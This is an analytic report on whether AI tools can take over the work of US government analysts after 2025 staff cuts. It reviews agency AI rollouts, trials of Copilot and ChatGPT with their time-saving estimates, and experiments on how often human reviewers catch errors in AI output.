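Other officials describe AI as a way to reduce routine work. Zachary Whitman, who prepared GSA's AI strategy, wrote that the agency's initial priority was "drudge reduction" (Whitman (2025), in *AI strategies and compliance plan*). Michael Lynch, GSA's deputy administrator, said in April 2026 that the aim was to "not replace people" but to move their time to more valuable work, and that this would help with "some of the workforce challenges we've had" (Washington Technology (2026), *GSA No. 2 talks ‘million hours challenge,’ scaling agency AI efforts*). An agency can start using AI to remove dull work and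 still come to depend on it once it has fewer people.

### From GSAi to USAi

GSA began developing its chatbot, GSAi, before DOGE arrived in January 2025. An employee told Wired that GSA had not released the chatbot because it was "janky", according to Gizmodo's *DOGE Is Replacing Fired Workers With a Chatbot*. About 150 staff tried GSAi in February 2025, and DOGE extended it to about 1,500 in March. Nolan (2025) reports in *Elon Musk’s DOGE is reportedly automating government tasks with an AI chatbot* that GSA had dismissed more than 1,000 people the month before, and that DOGE had closed the agency's technology consulting unit.

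GSA therefore didn't design the chatbot to replace the people who left, though DOGE sped up its release during the layoffs. The claim in Gizmodo's headline is a critic's interpretation. beSpacific's *DOGE Has Deployed Its GSAi Custom Chatbot for 1,500 Federal Workers* quotes the Wired report, which raises the suspicion as a question about whether giving everyone AI "legitimizes more layoffs".

An internal memo suggested that staff use GSAi to draft emails, create talking points, summarise text and write code. It also told them not to enter nonpublic information, including internal material on decisions the agency had not yet made. This ruled out much of what analysts do, because they usually work on decisions before the agency announces them. One user told Wired that GSAi was "about as good as an intern" and gave "generic and guessable answers". This is one person's opinion, and GSAi ran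 on models far weaker than those available in late 2026, so it is weak evidence of what current tools can do.

Later in 2025, GSA expanded GSAi into USAi, a platform where agencies can try out and compare AI models. More than 25 agencies were using it by June 2026, and another 16 were due to join by the end of the year, according to Nextgov/FCW's *GSA’s AI adoption is driving significant time savings, officials say*. GSA planned to start charging for it in fiscal 2027.

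USAi can do more than the original chatbot. Whitman lists drafting and summarising, as well as software built on USAi that finds errors in large datasets, summarises market research and gives contracting officers recommendations. Some of this overlaps with analysts' work. However, his list includes both current and planned uses, and he describes the software as support for remaining employees.

The platform's comparison feature may be more useful to analytic offices than its chatbot. An agency could give several models questions that its specialists have already answered and see which model, if any, does well enough. Ideally it would do this while the specialists still work there and can grade the answers.

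### The million-hour goal

GSA reportedly lost nearly 40% of its staff. Through its Million Hour Challenge, it aims to move one million hours of staff time from low-value to high-value work in fiscal 2026 and 2027. The plan in GSA's *Federal EOA Playbook* (2026), a guide for other agencies, includes automation, but GSA also counts time it frees by dropping unnecessary tasks and simplifying others.

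In June 2026 Lynch reported about 900,000 hours saved. He attributed about 400,000 to automation and the other 500,000 to employees who had pointed out work that GSA could eliminate or improve. FedManager's *GSA Reports Massive Jump in AI Use as It Touts 900,000 Hours* credits AI with the whole total, but Lynch's quoted words don't support that, since cutting unneeded work can save time without AI.

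GSA may not have saved even the 400,000 hours yet. In April Lynch said the agency had "currently identified" about 400,000 hours, and in June he said it had been "able to unlock" the same number. GSA may have automated all the work it had identified within two months, or Lynch may have described the same estimate more confidently.

It is also unclear how much of this automation involves language models. Since 2019 GSA has deployed more than 190 automated applications, many of them bots that follow fixed rules. One bot looks up the lowest prices for goods that staff need to order. It saved almost 5,000 hours on nearly 20,000 orders in 2022, or about 15 minutes each, according to GSA's *Have you heard abot it* (2022). This is clerical work, and GSA was automating it well before the cuts.

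GSA does the counting itself. Its playbook estimates a project's savings before anyone builds it:

hours saved per year = people who do the task × weekly hours each spends on it × 52

In the playbook's example, a bot collects information about a company from two government databases to help a contracting officer decide whether the company is a responsible supplier. GSA projects a saving of 4,000 hours a year, about what 77 people would spend on the task at an hour a week each. The formula counts all the time staff now spend on the task as saved, without subtracting time for checking the bot's results. GSA notes that some of its totals for 2019 to 2025 are unaudited estimates of this kind. It doesn't seem to have published an audit of the 2026 figures or a different method for calculating them.

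If GSA actually saved a million hours each year, that would equal the work of about 480 full-time employees. GSA's Public Buildings Service alone lost about 2,600 people, so meeting the goal would offset less than a fifth of that service's losses.

Lynch said that about 70% of GSA's staff regularly used AI by June 2026, up from about 15% at the start of Trump's second term. Many employees evidently find the tools useful, but these figures don't show whether they use them to do the work of people who left.

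### Cutting first

GSA's best evidence that an office can shrink and improve comes from its own finance office, which did both before modern chatbots existed. During a 24-month hiring freeze from 2018 to 2020, the office went from 450 full-time posts to 343, partly by abolishing vacancies. Staff stopped producing reports customers no longer needed, simplified or standardised 45 processes and built more than 20 bots. On-time certification of funds rose from 87.7% to 95.9%, and the office's score in the federal employee survey rose from 66% to 88%.

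GSA argues that the freeze gave employees an "added incentive" to automate their work. This is a reasonable argument for cutting before the tools are ready, since people in a fully staffed office have less reason to change how they work. The finance office also dropped some work as it shrank, such as second reviews that had not been finding discrepancies. An accounting office can check fairly easily whether a review catches anything, but an agency would find this much harder with a toxicity assessment.

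Automation also depends on people who know the work. GSA's method starts by having experts map each step of a process, and the playbook lists missing experts and poor documentation among the common pitfalls. Some of the people who took the 2025 resignation offers could probably have explained the work to a software developer.

In 2025 agencies generally seem to have cut staff first and looked for ways to manage the work later. The June 2026 playbook congratulates agencies on "right-sizing their workforces" and says they "must now tackle the workload challenge associated with decreased resources". *OPM Directs Agencies to Prioritize AI and Tech Hiring in FY2027 Workforce* (Bordoloi, 2026) reports that in August 2026 OPM told agencies to assess how new technology would affect their staffing needs, in plans due on 30 September. Most deferred resignations had taken effect exactly a year before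 that deadline. Some agencies may have made such an assessment before the cuts, but the Public Buildings Service did not.

### The search for an analytic office

OPM's 2027 budget proposal gives both staffing and technology plans for individual offices, which makes it a good place to look for AI taking over analysts' work. These are the planned full-time posts, rounded:

| OPM office | Posts, fiscal 2026 | Posts, fiscal 2027 | Planned technology |
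|---|---|---|---|
| Workforce policy | 124 | 109 | AI to update job standards |
| Inspector general | 114 | 101 | Generative AI to support oversight |
| Finance | 63 | 57 | Possible use of AI in financial reporting |
| Equal employment opportunity | 5 | 4 | AI in handling complaints |
| Retirement services | 863 | 863 | Online applications and automation |

The workforce policy office comes closest to a case of AI replacing staff. Its staff write government-wide guidance on hiring, pay and job classification, which makes many of them analytic staff. OPM wants to cut 15 of the office's posts and spend $2.5 million on AI and machine learning to update the standards that define federal jobs and the qualifications they require. OPM expects this to speed up updates and make the standards cheaper to maintain, which suggests staff would have less work to do.

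However, OPM attributes the office's lower personnel costs to a restructuring that began in 2025. It doesn't name an AI tool or say that the 15 posts belonged to people who wrote the standards. It also plans to spend $10 million training human-resources staff across the government, four times as much as on the AI project.

The inspector general's office plans to use generative AI too, but it wants to hire replacements for a small portion of the law enforcement staff it lost, so it evidently doesn't expect AI to do all of their work.

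Retirement services has the clearest results from new technology. OPM took an average of 38 days to approve digital retirement applications, compared with 94 for paper ones, according to figures from November 2025 in OPM (2026). The comparison may exaggerate the benefit, because OPM still needs to extend the online system to disability and deferred retirements, which may take longer to process. But digital forms probably still save time. OPM nevertheless proposes to keep all 863 posts in retirement services while cutting the policy office by 12%, though it reports no results from AI there.

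Elsewhere, agencies have relied on people for work that resembles analysis. In 2026 GSA asked its senior leaders which problems they lacked the staff to solve, and chose 30 employees from more than 300 applicants to work on five of them in addition to their normal jobs. Lynch compared the group to an internal consulting firm. The IRS reassigned AI specialists to cover for departed colleagues, which is the opposite of AI replacing analysts. The Transportation Department's use of AI to draft rules is closer to replacement, although drafting is only part of making a rule.

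There seems to be no public record of an analytic office where a named AI tool took over the work of a team that left. Such an office may exist without being reported, because agencies publish little about how teams divide their work, and the intelligence agencies publish almost nothing. Agencies do publish lists of their AI uses, and they could add who did each task before the tool was introduced, whether those people still work there, and who now checks the output.

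## What do government trials show about AI doing analysts' work?

In government trials, many staff said they wrote and summarised faster with AI. Most of the trials relied on users' estimates of the time they had saved. Only a few had the results graded or compared users with colleagues who didn't have the tool. There is much less evidence about whether the work is as good, and none of the trials below measured whether an office could do without an analyst.

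Most of these trials took place in 2024 and early 2025. They tested ChatGPT or Microsoft 365 Copilot, which adds a language model to Word, Outlook and other office software. Companies replace the models behind these products without renaming them, so the trials tested older and probably weaker versions than those available in late 2026.

### Time that users said they saved

In the largest trial, 20,000 British government employees in 12 organisations had access to Copilot for three months in late 2024. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) reports an average saving of 26 minutes a day, based on 7,115 survey responses. Respondents chose their daily saving from a set of ranges, from less than five minutes to more than an hour, and about 17% noticed no clear saving. The trial had no comparison group.

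People who like a tool may be more likely to answer a survey about it. When GSA evaluated its own chatbot, for example, frequent users were more likely to take the survey. The median user had entered only six prompts in the first five weeks.

Pennsylvania's figure is much higher. In its year-long pilot, 175 volunteers from 14 state agencies used ChatGPT Enterprise, the business version of the chatbot. The Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Lessons from Pennsylvania’s Generative AI Pilot with ChatGPT* (2025) reports that users saved 95 minutes a day by their own estimates, but notes that the volunteers did not represent the state's workforce. The Commonwealth later said that the 95 minutes applied only to days when people used the tool. Because 48% of participants used it sporadically, the average saving across all workdays would be lower. Someone who used it two days a week, for example, would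 save an average of 38 minutes a day over a five-day week. The NC Department of State Treasurer's *Lessons from NC Treasurer’s Office Generative AI Pilot with ChatGPT* (2025) reports estimates of 30 to 60 minutes or more from a similar pilot.

The State Department's chatbot, StateChat, saves people about two hours a week on average, according to Gray Barrett, a technology official at the department (quoted in Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*). The department surveyed users in August and September 2025 and received 2,706 usable responses. Smith (2026) reports in *State Department Publishes Generative AI Playbook Built Around StateChat Rollout* that the average saving was 1.6 hours a week for each task. Employees chose whether to take part, and the department said statistical inference was not appropriate, so the survey can't establish the average saving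 across StateChat's more than 62,000 users.

The official totals are too low for every user to be saving two hours a week. Across 62,000 users, that would come to 124,000 hours a week. *How the State Department Is Putting Generative AI to Work*, from TMF, the federal technology fund that helped pay for StateChat, claims savings of 20,000 hours a week for the most common uses and projects nearly 2 million hours for 2026. The projection works out at about 37 minutes a week per user. The two-hour figure and the official totals could both be right if the two hours apply only to people who use StateChat regularly.

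The CDC estimates that its own chatbot has saved 41,460 staff hours over more than 3 million chats, which is less than a minute per chat. Many chats may have saved no time, or the agency may have counted the time saved in only some of them.

Diaries can reduce some of the guesswork. Britain's Department for Business and Trade asked its 1,000 Copilot users to record each task for a week in November 2024, and analysed 300 diaries. The Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) compares how long each task took with the user's estimate of how long it would have taken without Copilot. If users discarded the result, or did the task only because they had Copilot, the evaluators counted the time as lost. This correction removed much of the apparent saving:

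| Task | Hours saved per task, before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting a report or briefing | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Summarising research | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Transcribing or summarising a meeting | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Data analysis | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| Editing a report or briefing | 1.7 | 0.4 |
| Writing an email | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Making a presentation | 0.8 | 0 |

Multiplying the corrected savings for every type of task by the number of tasks gives a saving of about two hours a week for each diary, or roughly 25 minutes a day. About two-thirds of that came from drafting reports and emails and from summarising meetings, messages and research. The total is close to the 26 minutes a day in the cross-government trial, but the two figures aren't independent, because the department also took part in that trial. Both figures also depend on people's guesses about how long they would have taken without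 Copilot.

### Users compared with non-users

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions did have a comparison group in its trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot. In early 2025 it surveyed 1,716 Copilot users and 2,535 similar staff without a licence, and asked how long they spent each day on eight routine tasks, such as writing emails and searching for information. *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) reports a saving of 19 minutes a day.

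That estimate depends heavily on adjusting for people's interest in AI. The groups differed by 10 minutes without any adjustment, and by 11 or 12 after adjusting for grade, job, age and health. The difference rose to 19 only when the department also adjusted for interest in AI. The department argues that enthusiasts spend longer on some tasks anyway, which hides part of Copilot's benefit. It chose this method before collecting the data, so it couldn't pick the most flattering result afterwards. But the survey measured interest in AI after users had had Copilot for months, and using Copilot may have increased their interest. If so, the adjustment could distort the estimate.

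The 19 minutes also seem to be an average per task rather than a daily total, because estimates for single tasks go as high as 26 minutes. Eight tasks at 19 minutes each would be about two and a half hours. Yet when the department asked users directly, only 30% said they saved more than an hour a day. The comparison is evidence that Copilot saved some time, but the amount remains uncertain.

### Watching people work and grading the results

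Trials that rely on surveys can't show whether faster work is also good. To find out, the Department for Business and Trade watched 11 people do short tasks, six with Copilot and five without. An analyst who didn't know who had used Copilot then scored the results from 1 to 5.

| Task | Minutes with Copilot | Minutes without | Accuracy with Copilot | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising reports | 12.6 | 41.6 | 4 | 2.5 |
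| Writing emails | 7.5 | 7.7 | 4.3 | 4 |
| Data analysis in Excel | 25.0 | 20.6 | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| Making slides | 10.8 | 18.5 | 1.5 | 5 |

Copilot users summarised reports in less than a third of the time and more accurately. They made slides quickly but badly, and analysed data more slowly and less accurately. That last result contradicts the diaries, in which users reported saving more than half an hour on each data analysis. They may have misjudged the savings, or their everyday work may have suited Copilot better than the test did. Only 11 people took part, so differences in skill could explain any of these results. The department treats the results only as a supplement to its other findings.

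An earlier Australian test had the opposite result for summaries. In early 2024 the Australian Securities and Investments Commission, which regulates companies and financial markets, had staff and an AI model summarise submissions to a parliamentary inquiry. The model was Llama 2 70B, which Meta had released the year before. Assessors who didn't know that AI had written some of the summaries gave the human ones 81% of the available points and the model's 47%. They found the model's summaries missed nuance and context, and thought checking them might create extra work. The model was weak even by 2024 standards, so the test is mainly of historical interest, though people still cite it.

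Newer models have done much better when professionals grade them. In *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI had experienced workers from 44 occupations compare finished work by people and by AI models without knowing which was which. They judged the work of the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, at least as good as the human work in just under half of the comparisons. Three months later, OpenAI reported about 71% for its own GPT-5.2. Newer models have since replaced both.

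OpenAI sells AI models, so it has an interest in such results, although it ranked a competitor's model first. The choice of tasks is a bigger problem for judging analysts' work. The 44 occupations include financial analysts and compliance officers but no economists, statisticians or intelligence analysts. The tasks also come with instructions and the necessary files, whereas a government analyst often has to work out what question to answer and which data to distrust. None of the government trials described here had specialists grade a current model's complete policy paper or intelligence assessment.

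### Sorting responses to a public consultation

When an agency asks the public about a proposed rule, staff may have to read thousands of replies. The British government's Incubator for AI built a tool called Consult to help. A language model reads all the replies and proposes a list of themes. Officials can change the list before the model assigns each reply to one or more themes.

In *Consult Evaluation* (2025), Makinson, Lowe and colleagues tested the tool on a Scottish consultation about regulating cosmetic procedures such as injections. The consultation received replies from 2,075 individuals and 132 organisations, according to the Scottish Government's *Regulation and licensing of non-surgical cosmetic procedures*. Six expert reviewers divided the replies among themselves and corrected the themes that Consult had assigned. For each reply, the evaluators then calculated a score called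 F1:

F1 = 2C / (2C + E + M)

C is the number of themes Consult assigned correctly, E is the number of extra themes the reviewer removed, and M is the number of missed themes the reviewer added. If Consult found two of three themes and added no wrong ones, the score is 4 / (4 + 0 + 1), or 0.8. The average score was 0.76, and reviewers changed nothing for 60% of the replies. In an earlier evaluation, two human reviewers' themes scored 0.81 when compared with each other, and the reviewers agreed completely on 62% of replies.

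Consult therefore came close to matching a second person, though the comparison may overstate its performance. The Scottish reviewers saw Consult's answer before they gave their own and spent a median of 23 seconds on each reply, so some may have accepted themes they wouldn't have chosen themselves.

The errors had little effect on the overall ranking of themes, moving each theme by about one place on average. But even a small move can change which theme an official would take to be the public's main concern. For one question, Consult counted 318 mentions of the top theme and 277 of the next. After the reviewers' corrections, the second theme led by 329 to 250.

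Consult was worst at noticing that a reply didn't fit any theme on the list. It used the label "other" 47 times, while the reviewers used it 793 times. Some of those 793 were reviewers' mistakes, and most of the missing themes had appeared in a longer list that Consult produced at the start, so keeping more of that list might help. But the weakness matters for American agencies because they must respond to significant comments on a proposed rule even if only one person makes them. A company that points out a flaw in the agency's model may be the only one to do so, and ranking comments by frequency would put its objection last.

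### From minutes to posts

Even if users' estimates are accurate, the savings are smaller than the staff cuts. Two hours is 5% of a 40-hour week, while the federal workforce shrank by 12% and the EPA by about twice that. It is also hard to turn scattered minutes into the work of a missing colleague:

posts freed = people × (minutes saved − extra checking) × usable share / minutes in a working day

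Suppose 17 people each work 442 minutes a day and save 26 of them. If they need no extra time for checking and can use all the saved time for a missing colleague's work, together they free one full post. If checking takes each person six minutes that they didn't count, and they can use only half of the remaining 20 minutes, they free less than 0.4 of a post. The amounts deducted here are invented, but the trials suggest that both kinds of loss are real.

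The time saved on each task is small. Copilot users at the Department for Business and Trade performed an average of 1.14 actions with it per working day. Saving ten minutes on meeting notes can help someone finish an email, but few of a departed analyst's tasks can be done in ten minutes.

At the Department for Work and Pensions, 89% of those who saved time put some of it into other tasks, and about 60% used some to improve their work or plan ahead. A few civil servants at the Department for Business and Trade used some of theirs for a lunchtime walk. These uses are beneficial, but only some of the time saved could go towards a departed colleague's work. The Department for Business and Trade found no robust evidence that the savings had raised productivity, though it collected little data on this. Colleagues without Copilot had not noticed any improvement.

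Checking an AI tool's answers can use up the time it saves. Some regular StateChat users who reported no time savings blamed the time they spent verifying its answers. One Copilot user at the Department for Work and Pensions had to go back and check that results were relevant, and felt it would have been better to do the job manually from the start. Others may save time by checking too little, which would look like a success in a survey of time savings.

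### The case that these trials are out of date

The trials mostly tested tools that answer one request at a time, rather than agentic systems, which can plan a series of steps, search for documents, run calculations and return a finished product. Pennsylvania's results, for example, don't include any use of Deep Research, a ChatGPT feature that reads many sources and writes a report with references. If an agentic system could do a literature search that takes an analyst two weeks, it would free one large block of time, which an office could use more easily than many small savings to cover for someone who had left.

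Agencies are moving in this direction. The State Department plans to have StateChat coordinate several agents. Joe Croghan, an official at the National Institutes of Health, said in October 2026 that his institute had moved within a year from AI for personal productivity to "purpose-built applications". A three-month trial may also miss some of the benefit because users need time to learn a new tool.

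This is a good reason not to treat 26 minutes as a ceiling. But early trials can overstate the benefit, because they attract volunteers and the novelty wears off. In the cross-government trial, Copilot use in Outlook fell by 10% from its peak before the three months were over. Participants who tried early Copilot agents found that the agents struggled to identify which documents their answers came from. Developers may have fixed this since, but agencies would have to test whether they have. When an agent does more of the work, its reviewer also has more steps to check.

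### What AI can take over so far

The best evidence that AI can replace analysts' work is for the first round of sorting consultation replies into known themes. Consult did that about as consistently as a second person would. The reviewers hoped eventually to check only a sample, but they weren't yet confident enough and checked every reply in this trial. AI can probably also replace most manual note-taking in meetings, though the trials measured the time saved and not the accuracy of the notes.

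The trials support using AI to help staff draft, summarise and search. Pennsylvania's staff used ChatGPT to help consolidate 93 computing policies into 34, but people still had to decide what the new policies should require. When users edited ChatGPT's work, they most often added nuance from their own experience. The tools of that time were also unreliable for research that depends on exact sources. One Pennsylvania employee asked ChatGPT for relevant court cases and found that the cases it gave did not exist or did not contain the law in question. The evidence on data analysis is contradictory.

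None of the trials tested whether AI can judge which of two conflicting health studies to believe, notice that several intelligence reports rely on the same informant, or advise against a decision that an agency's leaders want. The closest evidence is users' opinions of Copilot in 2024. Policy teams in the cross-government trial said it struggled with nuance and with sources containing conflicting opinions. At the Department for Business and Trade, legal and policy staff found it less suitable for their work than human resources or communications staff did.

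## How well do people catch errors in AI-written analysis?

In almost every use of AI that the government trials support, a person checks the result. In experiments published since 2025, people reviewing AI output caught between a quarter and 82% of the planted errors. They were good at spotting wrong digits but much worse at spotting mistakes that require some understanding of the subject.

### Wrong answers and missing ones

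Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, or to overlook what it left out. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick demonstrated both in an experiment with an imperfect decision aid. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* calls them commission and omission errors. An analyst makes a commission error by copying a wrong death rate from an AI summary despite having the study with the right one, and an omission error by approving a summary that leaves out the only study with a contrary result.

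Many of the best experiments come from medicine, because doctors' answers can be compared with a known diagnosis. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews an experiment in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. In cases where the AI missed a cancer, the readers typically found 71% of the cancers without the AI but only 39% with it. The sample was small and contained far more AI errors than a clinic would see. Still, the readers had the same images both times, and the lack of a prompt seems to have made them less likely to notice the cancers.

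### Why a polished draft is harder to check

A person's rough draft usually shows where its author was unsure. It has gaps, clumsy sentences and notes in the margin, and a reviewer can spend most of the time on those. A language model's draft is equally polished throughout, so a reviewer can't tell from the writing which parts to check most closely.

*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) reports on several models that took the written exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal, which settles disputes over public contracts. Every model scored zero for its use of legal provisions, and some cited statutes that don't exist. Yet the models' judgments at first seemed legally valid even to the exam's expert jury.

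Sánchez considers it plausible that fluency increases automation bias but found no study that tested this directly. The difficulty of checking a written conclusion may matter more than its fluency. A doctor can check a spot that AI has marked on a scan by looking at it, but checking a written conclusion takes much the same reasoning as reaching one.

Very large errors are easier to notice than moderate ones. In *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative* (2026), a ChatGPT coding model wrote statistical programs, and one measure of their error varied by billions between attempts, compared with 0.029 for programs that people submitted. Most analysts would question a result like that, but an estimate of avoided deaths that is half the correct figure can look normal.

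### Experiments with planted errors

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 online workers check greenhouse gas figures from company reports. The experimenters had chosen the figures and planted the kinds of errors that real models make, but the workers believed an AI had extracted them. Workers saw each figure next to the original table, with the rules for a correct answer on the same screen.

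Other experiments tested professionals. Biro and colleagues asked physicians to review AI-drafted messages to patients, according to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026). In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings the experimenters had deliberately made wrong.

| Reviewers | Planted error | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| Online workers | Wrong digits | 82% |
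| Online workers | Right table, wrong year or category | 77% |
| Online workers | Figure that breaks a reporting rule | 31% |
| Physicians | Errors and omissions in messages | About 25–33% |
| Education experts | Rating wrong by 2 points | 29% |
| Education experts | Rating wrong by 4 points | 55% |

The tasks differ too much to show whether physicians are better or worse at catching errors than online workers. But the first three rows can be compared with each other, because they come from the same people doing the same job. Those people could spot a mismatch between two numbers, but they missed more than two-thirds of the errors they could catch only by understanding a rule shown on the screen.

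People don't always correct the errors they notice. The education experts changed their own rating in 21% of cases after seeing a wrong AI rating, and in 17% after seeing a correct one.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in which 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT if they wished. The half offered the original recommendations scored 84.9%. The other half were offered recommendations in which the experimenters had inserted serious errors for three of the six cases, and they scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 points. If all of it came from the three altered cases, the errors lowered scores on those cases by about 28 points.

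In a much-cited 2023 experiment, Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave GPT-4 to some of 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. Consultants with GPT-4 worked faster and better than those without it on tasks that suited the model. The researchers also set a business problem they had chosen to be beyond the model, in which interview notes changed the meaning of the figures in a spreadsheet. About 84% of the consultants without AI solved it, compared with 60% to 70% of those with AI. Newer models could probably solve that problem, but people still have to work out which tasks are beyond the model they are using.

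Workers in Beck's study who could earn a £0.75 bonus for being among the most accurate tenth did no better than the rest, though a larger bonus might have worked. The effort of making a correction made more difference. Workers who had to supply the right figure whenever they rejected one rejected fewer figures, including fewer wrong ones.

The evidence on time pressure is weaker. Participants who took longer caught more errors once Beck and colleagues adjusted for other differences, but the simple correlation between time and accuracy was close to zero. Earlier research they cite found that people follow an AI's suggestions more closely when time is short. If so, analysts on a deadline may catch fewer errors than these participants did.

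Some results are more encouraging. *For the record*, a review of software that writes medical notes, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Such errors are probably easier to catch because the reviewer can compare the note with what the speaker said. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial with real patients, found no detectable sign in doctors' notes that the doctors had copied the AI's assessments, but it did not measure whether they caught the AI's mistakes.

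### Do specialists catch more than generalists?

The value of the specialists whom agencies kept depends partly on whether they catch AI errors better than other staff do. The clearest comparison comes from a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which Sánchez also reviews. Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

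| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience made almost no difference when the advice was good, but when it was bad, the most experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely as beginners to get the answer right. Even so, they got over half of these cases wrong. An agency that tested its staff only on sound drafts could therefore conclude that it didn't need its specialists. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, likewise reports that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong AI output more often.

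Other experiments suggest that being a professional isn't enough to catch an AI's errors. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, showed 1,339 Greek teachers a pupil's exercise that already had a grade of 5 out of 10. The teachers could see which answers were right, so they could work out that the fair grade was 8 in some versions and 2 in others. When the fair grade was 8 and the teachers believed a colleague had given the 5, their own grades were off by about 1.4 points on average. The error was 22% larger when they believed an AI had given the 5. When the fair grade was 2, the supposed source of the 5 made no clear difference. Younger, highly educated teachers who were confident with technology deferred most to the harsh AI grade, and they are probably also among the keenest to use AI.

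Experience can make reviewers more likely to miss errors. Mosier and colleagues found that experienced pilots were more likely than others to miss problems that their automated systems had not flagged. The doctors in Pakistan had all completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output, yet bad advice still lowered their scores. The course may have helped, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

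Knowledge of the particular subject seems to help people catch AI errors more than general education or familiarity with AI does. That fits the results for radiologists and for Beck's online workers, who did worst when they had to understand emissions accounting. However, none of these experiments compared a toxicologist with a capable generalist on the same AI-written toxicity assessment, which is the comparison an agency would need.

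Missing errors doesn't by itself make it a mistake to use AI, because good advice can help more often than bad advice harms. AI improves a reviewer's results overall if the share of its advice that is right exceeds

(U − W) / (R − W)

U is how often the reviewer is right without AI, R is how often they are right when the AI's advice is correct, and W is how often they are right when its advice is wrong. For the very experienced radiologists, R is 82% and W is 46%. If they would have been right 75% of the time without AI (an invented figure), the AI would have to be right in about 80% of cases before it improved their accuracy. The formula counts all mistakes equally, so an agency would need a more accurate AI if the AI tends to fail in the cases that matter most.

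### Does relying on AI weaken the skill of checking it?

The best measurement comes from four Polish clinics that introduced AI to help doctors find growths during colonoscopies. Sánchez reports that 19 experienced doctors, when working without AI, found at least one growth of the relevant type in 28.4% of procedures in the three months before it was introduced and 22.4% in the three months after. The patients may have differed between the two periods, and nobody knows whether the decline lasted. The study measured how well doctors find growths themselves, which is a related but different skill from checking an AI's findings.

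*Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* reports a laboratory experiment in which 100 people classified images with help from an AI that made a consistent error, and then continued without it. They made fewer mistakes once the AI was gone, but still made more than a comparison group of 99 people who had never had its help. They had apparently learned some of the AI's error as if it were a rule.

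People's own accounts are less useful here, because those who have missed an error usually don't know it. *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning* reports interviews with trainee family doctors in Germany. Most said that decisions remained theirs, and one said they would never simply adopt an AI's answer. Only three recalled a case in which AI had come close to influencing them strongly. The trainees may be right about themselves, but the doctors in Pakistan were also free to ignore ChatGPT, and its errors lowered their scores.

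It seems that nobody has yet tested policy analysts' ability to find errors before and after a long period of using AI.

### Two reports that outsiders corrected

In May 2025 a commission under Health Secretary Kennedy published its "Make America Healthy Again" report on children's health. Reporters from the news site NOTUS spent five days going through its 522 citations, according to Gizmodo's *RFK Jr.’s ‘Make America Healthy Again’ Report Cites Fake Studies*. NOTUS's *The MAHA Report Cites Studies That Don’t Exist* reports that seven of the sources did not seem to exist. The commission's report named the epidemiologist Katherine Keyes as first author of a paper on anxiety in teenagers, but she said she hadn't written it.

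Looking up the titles was enough to expose the invented papers, but researchers who had worked on some of the real ones had to explain how the report misdescribed them. The report cited a review as showing that therapy works at least as well as psychiatric medicine, but one of the review's statisticians told NOTUS that the review had not looked at therapy. Another scientist said her study, which the report used as evidence about children's sleep, was about college students.

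The administration removed the seven citations, described the errors as minor citation and formatting problems, and said the report's substance was unchanged. The White House did not confirm that anyone had used AI, according to KFF Health News' *MAHA Report Review Finds Erroneous, Made Up References; AI Use Suspected*. The case is therefore stronger evidence of poor checking than of the dangers of AI.

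Deloitte, the consulting firm, used AI in a 237-page report on the welfare system commissioned by Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, which published it in July 2025. Chris Rudge, who studies health and welfare law at Sydney University, noticed that the report credited a colleague, a professor of constitutional law, with a book far outside her field. He told reporters he knew at once that the book was either invented by AI or "the world's best kept secret" (Paoli, 2025, *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report*). The report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment.

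Deloitte issued a corrected version, in which it disclosed that it had used a language model. It said the changes did not affect the findings. CFO Dive reports that Deloitte refunded just over A$97,000 of its contract of about A$440,000.

In both cases, outside readers seem to have exposed every fault that became public, after a government department had published the document. The invented sources should have been the easiest to catch, since a clerk or a simple program could have looked them up. The misread studies are more worrying because their citations led to real papers, so checking that the sources existed would not have exposed the errors. It's impossible to tell from these two cases how often internal review fails, because errors that staff catch before publication rarely make the news.

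### Remedies for the individual reviewer

Links to sources make AI-written analysis quicker to check, which should help because people defer to AI more when its output is hard to verify. But a link shows only that a source exists. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM)* (2025), experimenters planted errors in a table of facts from published studies and asked a model to check it. The model approved nine of ten wrong publication dates and missed 40 entries that the experimenters had moved to the wrong place, and it cited page numbers in support. A reviewer who saw a page number beside each entry might well have checked no further. Reviewers have to read the relevant passage in the source, at least for the claims on which the conclusion depends.

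A checklist could plausibly help reviewers catch omissions by listing what a document should contain, though none of the experiments described here tested one. *Human-AI Collaboration Increases Efficiency in Regulatory Writing* (2025) lists errors that experts found in AI-drafted documents on drug studies. Some were omissions of doses, group sizes and control group results, which a checklist could cover. Others were false claims that an effect rose with the dose, which a reviewer would need the data and some training to notice.

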